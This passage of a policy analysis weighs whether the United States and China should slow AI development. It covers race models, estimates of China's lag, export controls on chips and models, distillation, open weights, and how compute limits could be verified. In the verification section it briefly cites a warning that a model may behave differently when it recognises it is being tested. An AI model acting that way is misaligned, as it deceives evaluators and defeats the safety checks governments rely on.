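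The game simplifies the real situation. Each government chooses once, at the same time as the other, whereas real governments watch each other and can start racing again. The game also assumes that both judge the danger to be equally large. If Beijing put q at 0.1, racing alone would be worth 3.6 to it, so it would race. If Washington put q at 0.4 but knew that Beijing would race, it would race too. The game treats each country as a single player and assumes that neither starts ahead. The payoff of 4 assumes that the winner makes a lasting gain. If racing alone were worth only 2.9, mutual restraint would be better even with no danger.

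Nobody can measure p, but it is probably not zero. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but have not rejected it, much like their American counterparts. Talk of a race may lower p. Xiao warns that if governments see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when they most need it.

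### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

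The team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that cuts its safety level, s, slightly improves its chance of winning. This gain matters more when enmity, e, is high, and when μ is low, since differences in skill then count for less. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that value is above 1.

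They also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
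| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. A more surprising finding is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

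When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The United States and China are closest to this case, because public tests show roughly what each country's models can do. This formula supports McGuire on one point, that a larger lead gives the leader room to be careful. It also supports Xiao, because less enmity makes the leader more careful at any size of lead.

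In the model, though, a leader with room to be careful always uses it. Trump might not use it, since in September he wanted to keep the whole American lead. The model also has a single finishing line, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careless team in second place harms nobody. Real developers also copy each other, which the teams in the model cannot do.

### How far behind China is

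Most estimates measure the gap by how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, uses its own set of tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and had earlier evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focuses on hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete, according to Tom's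 Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Period | What they measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | General ability, best Chinese models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
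| July 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3 (Epoch's method) | About 5 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Everyday usefulness, Kimi K3 (Artificial Analysis index) | About 1.5 | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Length of task, best open models | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| By November 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

The low figure for Kimi K3 explains why so many people thought in July that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. But scaling01 notes that more than half of the Artificial Analysis index is agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is especially good. The model was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older in advanced mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well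 below the newest frontier models in hacking.

Measuring the gap in test scores can mislead even more than measuring it in months. In early October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent, because DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model had 47, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. The October and November scores come from different tests. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, and American companies had released stronger models.

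*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every model by one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era. Once most models do well on a test, it cannot show how far apart the best ones are. The estimates in months are therefore more informative than a gap of 3 per cent, and most fall between four and eight months.

These estimates may still understate the American lead because they are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly.

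Forecasts of the gap between open and closed models disagree more than measurements of it. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, calculates that the length of tasks they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. By contrast, scaling01's trend lines for open and closed models on Epoch's index never cross.

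A government thinking of slowing down needs to know how long its rival will take to reach today's frontier. That can be longer than the usual measure of the gap suggests. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026, and scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will match it in March 2027, eleven months later. The wait would be about nine months if the fastest-improving Chinese companies keep up their pace.

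### What an American slowdown would cost

American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk takes this figure from IFP, an American think tank. IFP estimates that this advantage should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, but thinks Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones.

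ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which in cycling means riding close behind another rider to save energy. A follower can copy methods the leader has tested and buy specialised training data a few months later at a fraction of the price. Stolen secrets and published research also help. Because a follower loses some of this help when the leader slows down, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down considerably without losing its lead.

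By a rough calculation, a moderate limit on American compute would shrink the US lead, and a severe one might eliminate it. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, the lead due to compute would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If Chinese companies still made up six and a half months through distillation, about three would remain. If they made up half the lead, as they do now, nearly five would remain. If American companies gave up three-quarters of their compute, the same two assumptions about distillation would leave a lead of between zero and about three months.

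Delaying the release of models looks safer still. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to copy it. Anthropic tested this on a small scale in 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview from the general public and released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, about two months later. No Chinese model had overtaken either by July. But the test involved only one company and a short delay, and Anthropic's researchers kept working in the meantime.

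ChinaTalk's conclusion holds less well for a long slowdown. Chinese companies that no longer had new American models to copy might put more effort into their own ideas, and once they caught up they would have no reason to stop. Amodei accepts this limit in his essay on pacing, saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. David Sacks argues from the same numbers that the United States must not slow down at all. He says the country is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

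Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none could say how far ahead was enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough for people who hold this view. Anthropic has argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington closes the loopholes on chips and distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Qian suggests that a government with a 24-month lead might start worrying about something else.

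One such worry is that China has hidden strengths that would let it surge ahead during an American pause. Qian examines several:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and spare power cannot replace them.
- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.
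- **Data.** Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and the biggest Chinese platforms do not share what they hold, so both countries train their models on much the same Western internet.

This is a good answer to the fear of a sudden surge, but it is less reassuring about a pause of several years, during which China could make more of its own chips.

### Whether both countries want the same prize

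The payoff of 4 for racing alone makes most sense if the winner gets a permanent advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people in Washington came to believe after ChatGPT's release that human-level AI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks the competition with China is real but questions whether the winner's advantage would be permanent. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, notes that coming second in nuclear weapons made less difference during the Cold War than it might have in the Second World War. In this view, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a "super weapon" and on how deadly the rivalry is.

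Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's AI Plus programme is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, drug research and public services. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds the United States ahead in AI agents and China ahead in robots and other physical uses of AI. If China wants wide adoption more than a lead in the most powerful models, it would give up less by limiting those models, though it would resist any limit that also covered ordinary ones.

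But China may have taken this course partly out of necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A company without enough chips to build the largest models will look for other ways to compete. With enough chips, it might pursue superintelligence too. DeepSeek and Moonshot already compete on the same tests as American companies, so the two countries' aims overlap even if their governments describe them differently.

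The case for speed is strongest in military affairs. According to The Cipher Brief, Hegseth signed a Pentagon strategy in January 2026 based on the view that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. It quotes an expert who warns that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side adopts AI faster in its armed forces. That is a reason to deploy existing models faster, and it makes a few months' lead in building new ones look less valuable.

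The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power comes from using AI throughout the economy, so speed will not decide the contest. It adds that China may already be years ahead in such use, which requires public trust. If so, a safety rule that made hospitals and banks more willing to use AI could help the country that adopted it. The argument is convincing about economic strength, but it does not address the view that the first superintelligence will make factories and hospitals irrelevant to the balance of power.

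Some decisions do not depend on who is ahead. Daniel Remler of the think tank CNAS favors measuring the dangers of Chinese AI in absolute terms rather than relative to American AI (CNAS, 2026). If a Chinese model can break into a power grid, the grid's operator needs to fix its software, whether American models gained the same ability four months earlier or fourteen.

### American companies race each other

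The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and one between the two superpowers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley leaders often say they cannot slow down because of China, though the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

If OpenAI delayed a model by two months, it would probably lose more customers to Anthropic than to any Chinese company. Anthropic released Fable 5 about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, while the best Chinese model was about five months behind by Epoch's method. China's six leading AI companies also have far less revenue, together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. However, China's cheap open models do put pressure on American prices, and that pressure may grow.

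China matters less to the pace of American AI companies than to what Washington allows them to do, as Mike Johnson's warning against rushing to regulate showed. But if rivalry among those companies sets most of the pace, a single American rule covering all of them could slow it without any agreement with Beijing. No company would fall behind an American rival by obeying, and the country would risk only the part of its lead lost to the rule.

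### Findings that would change the answer

The case against the United States slowing down would be stronger if a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview well before March 2027 on new tests that its developers had not seen. It would also be stronger if the gap stayed at six or seven months even after American companies had blocked distillation and Washington had cut off rented chips, because Chinese developers would then depend less on American work than IFP estimates. The most important evidence would be that AI systems were speeding up their own development so much that a lead of a few months kept growing, since the first country to slow down might never catch up.

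Other results would favour restraint. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months as China lost access to chips and American models. If it does, the United States will have more room to slow down. If Chinese progress also stalls when American companies delay their releases, much of the fear about falling behind will prove mistaken. A Chinese decision to hold back one of its own leading models would raise p. Better evidence about q could matter more than any of these. If both governments came to believe that racing carried a risk of disaster well above one in four, each would prefer mutual restraint even to winning, but would still need a way to know the other was holding back.

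## Can safety talks be kept apart from chips, models and trade?

Washington tries to slow Chinese developers by limiting the chips they can buy and the American models they can use, and it tightened the chip limits three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. McGuire and Brookings both want to keep the safety talks separate from these disputes. So does the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao, who thinks separate meetings on chips "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But safety limits often have commercial effects, and the same few officials handle both safety and the trade disputes.

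### Chip controls and the H200

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to less powerful chips and more countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it tightened them again and added 140 entities to a trade blacklist, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Biden's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. In May the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). On 8 December 2025 Trump loosened the controls on China by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra (2026).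 In November 2026 his administration tightened the controls on chips in other countries.

The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China may not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the official terms for selling the H200 to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS used to refuse licences by default, but now considers each application. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it ships to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.

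The 25 per cent payment works as a tariff, though some accounts call it a fee or a revenue share. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from outside the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the United States for testing, and the government can tax them there.

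Just before the Beijing summit in May, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. None had arrived when the summit ended, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders and said China was trying to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

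Yet Chinese companies seem to have wanted the H200, and the opposition came mainly from their government. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s, without saying why or for how long.

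### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. A company in Beijing could rent thousands of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre to train a model. American rules from 2023 barred exports to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether renting out computing power counted as an export, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The think tank IFP forecast that rented capacity abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

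BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule applies worldwide and treats linked data centres as one, so a customer cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips at each of two connected sites. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

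Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of an online shop. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. American companies are exempt from this requirement.

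The rule could face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, and it supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along.

The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has said that Washington will tighten chip controls if it confirms that the most advanced chips reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive,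 Jensen Huang, told members of Congress behind closed doors that some American AI chips had ended up in China in breach of the rules, according to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who was present. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's, WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports.

### Access to Mythos and Fable

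Chinese institutions also want access to American models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Brookings reports that by July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank. Semafor, citing The New York Times, says he refused access to "Beijing", which makes the refusal sound more like a dispute between governments than the Brookings account does.

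The refusal is easy to defend, because Mythos could help intruders too. But it gave China a grievance about safety as well as commerce. When a Glasswing member fixes software used worldwide, Chinese users get the fix through ordinary updates. The programme presumably does much less for software that only Chinese banks and hospitals use.

In June the American government imposed limits of its own. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The government had begun to treat finished models like chips, as products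 that foreigners may need a licence to use.

In the Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use the latest American models to defend themselves. But they would leave access to those models off the agenda because it is now, as Triolo put it, "politically radioactive" in Washington.

### Distillation

According to TAG24, the White House accused Chinese entities in the spring of 2026 of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. One disputed method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on an American model's answers. Whether this is theft is arguable, since the company may have paid for the answers, though using them this way probably breaches the seller's terms.

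Chinese officials usually respond to American technology restrictions by attacking them. On 17 November the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the chip rule by saying that the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. Officials could make the same argument against limits on distillation, but it would not settle whether Chinese companies had copied American models.

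Distillation can also be a safety problem, because the new model may acquire the old one's skills without its safeguards. But a joint rule against distillation would mainly protect the American lead. If IFP is right that Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation, Beijing would give up a great deal by agreeing to the rule.

### Why open-weight models divide the two sides

In May Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state groups, TAG24 reports. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the only reliable way to keep a dangerous open-weight model from these groups is not to publish it.

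Chinese companies would lose more from this than American ones. Almost all Chinese models are open, according to Brookings, because their developers want people at home and abroad to build on them. If a Chinese company found that its new model could help a novice make a virus, it could sell access to a closed version with filters, as an American company would. But it would lose the customers who chose its models because they could run them on their own machines, and some foreign banks and hospitals would not want to send their data to a server in China.

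Open models also help China manage without Nvidia. DeepSeek has published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and an open-source project has made it run on Huawei's chips, Global Times reports. A limit on publishing weights could therefore hurt Chinese chipmakers too.

Washington is in a weak position to demand such a limit, because its own *AI Action Plan* promotes American open models for their "geostrategic value". A rule for both countries would be easier to defend if it covered only models that failed an agreed test for biological misuse. Most open models could then stay available, and companies would know why they had to withhold a particular model.

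### Chips for safety

If safety limits cost Chinese companies money, the United States could offer chips in return. China might, for example, promise to stop its companies from publishing models that failed a safety test, and the United States would let those companies buy or rent more computing power.

Beijing has good reason to want relief from the controls. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that they upset China more than almost anything, except perhaps Taiwan. But Beijing has turned away most of the H200s, so it probably wants something better than those chips, possibly access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A Chinese industry expert told Global Times that these machines were the remaining bottleneck in making chips domestically.

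The main Western supporters of safety talks oppose the trade. The Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan and Singer work, came out against it in May, and Sheehan expects governments to do safety work badly if they do it as a concession. Singer wants the two sides to compare tests that developers in both countries already run, so neither side should need a concession in return. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States should not even consider giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open models. They also oppose using the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is what export controls are for.

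Offering rewards for safety measures could also make China less careful. If Beijing expected to get chips in return for testing models for biological misuse, it would have a reason to delay tests it might otherwise have ordered for its own protection. It could also stop testing a month after receiving chips that would work for years.

There is still a reasonable case for trading chips for safety tests. Washington allows H200 sales to China in return for a 25 per cent cut, and it could have required safety tests as well without giving up any more of its lead. The H200 rule already requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers, so adding a condition about dangerous models would not be a big change.

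The trade would be safer for Washington if the chips were rented. For example, if a Chinese developer wanted to rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia, Washington could approve a six-month licence on condition that the developer test every model it trains there for biological misuse and not publish any that fail. If the developer broke the condition, Washington would refuse to renew the licence, and the developer would lose access to the chips within six months. This arrangement would follow Jervis's advice to split a bargain into small steps, and BIS would already be issuing licences under the November rule. The arrangement would still need some way to check the tests.

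Beijing probably would not agree. It let companies rent chips abroad before November, so it can tolerate some dependence on foreign supply, but the new rule is a reminder of how quickly Washington can cut that supply off. That power protects Washington but makes the deal less attractive to Beijing. Lithography machines would tempt Beijing more because it could keep them, but for the same reason Washington should not trade them for a promise. Trading chips for safety commitments is therefore worth trying only on a small scale, as a condition on licences that Washington was willing to grant anyway.

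### Whether the talks are already separate

In practice, the two governments have not kept AI safety separate from chips and trade. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in the same meetings in September, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). After the May summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed both AI guardrails and H200 chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, which the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent therefore leads the American side of the safety dialogue while running a department that helped write the controls China resents. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been more willing to sell chips to China, KJZZ reports.

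November 2026 was a test of whether the dialogue could survive new controls:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | The Commerce Department releases the rule on rented chips |
| 17 November | China's commerce ministry threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | China extends its suspension of a ban on exporting some critical minerals to the United States |
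| 25 November | Washington announces plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China |

The dialogue survived the chip rule, at least in official statements. China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, China called for more communication on AI safety in its readout of the Shenzhen meeting, which did not mention chips. China could then have retaliated by letting its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony resume, but it extended the ban's suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

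This suggests that separation can work, but Beijing also had other reasons to stay calm. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, and Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls. If so, the safety dialogue may have survived only because Beijing wanted to protect the whole relationship.

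There was also little dialogue to cancel. The Business Times expected officials to hold AI safety talks that week, but neither government has confirmed a formal session, and nobody has blamed the chip rule for that. A meeting of engineers a few days after the rule came out would have been much better evidence that safety talks can be kept apart from chip policy than a sentence in a readout.

Still, China can answer chip controls more forcefully by restricting mineral exports than by cancelling safety talks. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. When Biden tightened chip controls in December 2024, about two weeks after the Lima summit, China banned exports of several minerals to the United States but did not disown the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Cutting off minerals hurts American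 factories, whereas cancelling a safety meeting could leave China exposed to the same accidents as the United States. China's ability to restrict minerals may therefore protect the safety talks from the chip dispute better than any agreed agenda does.

Three deadlines in the next few months will further test whether safety talks can be kept separate. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, the minerals suspension ends on 27 January, and the deadline for data-centre licences falls three weeks later. Members of Congress are also considering bills on Blackwell sales and chip tracking, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress*.

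A cancelled AI session that Beijing blamed on chip controls would be evidence that linking safety talks to chips, models and trade does harm. So would a control that Washington knew it needed but postponed to protect a meeting. The case for separation would be stronger if the truce collapsed and the two sides' AI experts still met.

If a Chinese company withheld a dangerous model because its chip licence required it to, that would be evidence that linkage helps. A new Chinese safety rule would be weaker evidence, even if it came soon after a chip deal, because Beijing has adopted such rules without being offered anything. In May 2026, for example, it told developers to guard against losing control of AI agents. To show that a chip deal had produced extra safety measures, Washington would need to point to one that Beijing had refused to adopt before the offer.

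## Can each side check the other's promises?

Each government would want evidence that the other was holding back too, and some promises leave much more evidence than others.

### What each promise leaves behind

| Promise | Physical traces | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | Almost none | Written procedures and demonstrations |
| No training run exceeds a set size | Thousands of chips, a building, electricity and waste heat | The chips and what they computed |
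| Developers test models before release | Few | Test records and the model itself |
| Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons | Few from the AI, more from the laboratory | Whether dangerous data went into training |

The nuclear promise is the hardest to check. Nuclear command software is among each country's best-guarded secrets, and either government could replace it after an inspector left.

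Biological misuse is nearly as hard to detect by monitoring AI, because a finished model can run on ordinary consumer hardware. Inspectors might do better to examine how models are trained. IFP suggests that companies could prove they had not trained on research into making viruses more dangerous, without revealing the rest of their data.

A Chinese promise to test models would be easier to check than an American one. Americans can download most Chinese models and repeat the tests. Chinese officials would need an American developer's help to test a closed model, and proof that customers were using the version they had tested. Even then, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as the Tsinghua scholar Dong (2026) warns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

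Most research on verification concerns limits on training, because training leaves the most traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks: whether the chips did the work their owner declared, whether that work obeyed the rule, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the country has other, undeclared chips. A country that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks.

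### Counting chips and finding data centres

A count of chips can start at the factories that make them, because there are so few factories. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could record each chip there, then visit a random sample of data centres to confirm that the chips were where their owners said. This would reveal the location and size of the data centres, but Baker and colleagues point out that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

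Chips already sold are the main gap in verification. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Epoch AI figures used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. Hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner. A cheat could also smuggle new chips or make them in secret, although Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. Researchers can already make a partial count from public sources, but a full count would need help from Chinese chipmakers.

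Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusually large for a building of 2,000 square metres. One program for reading satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

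Electricity records have a similar limit, because even a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A government could also hide a data centre underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing, which protects computing secrets but limits what the images can verify.

Timing a chip's replies can also help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Malaysia that quickly is not in Beijing. The method reveals little except a rough location, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

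*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews two other checks. Live video inspection of data centres is relatively established and intrusive mainly during setup. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer would be new to export control. The paper argues that using such tools to enforce export controls would also test the tools for later AI agreements.

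If Washington first uses location checks to catch smugglers, Beijing will see them as part of the export controls it resents and could resist their use in verifying an agreement. An honest count of chips would also expose any banned ones in Chinese data centres, so Beijing might refuse a count even if it intended to obey the limit on training. The two sides might need an amnesty for chips already in China before verification could begin.

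### Checking what the chips computed

Finding a data centre is only the start. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its work without special tools. An early design for such tools came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a "fingerprint", a short code calculated from the part of the model in the chip's memory.
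2. The developer keeps a record of the training data, the settings and the state of the model at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer produces the record behind each fingerprint, and computers that both sides trust rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match.

A developer that broke the limit would have to admit the run, forge a convincing record or stop the chips from saving fingerprints.

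Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Checking about 232,000 a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A world with 20.2 million chips of the same speed would need about 470 inspectors, still a small agency.

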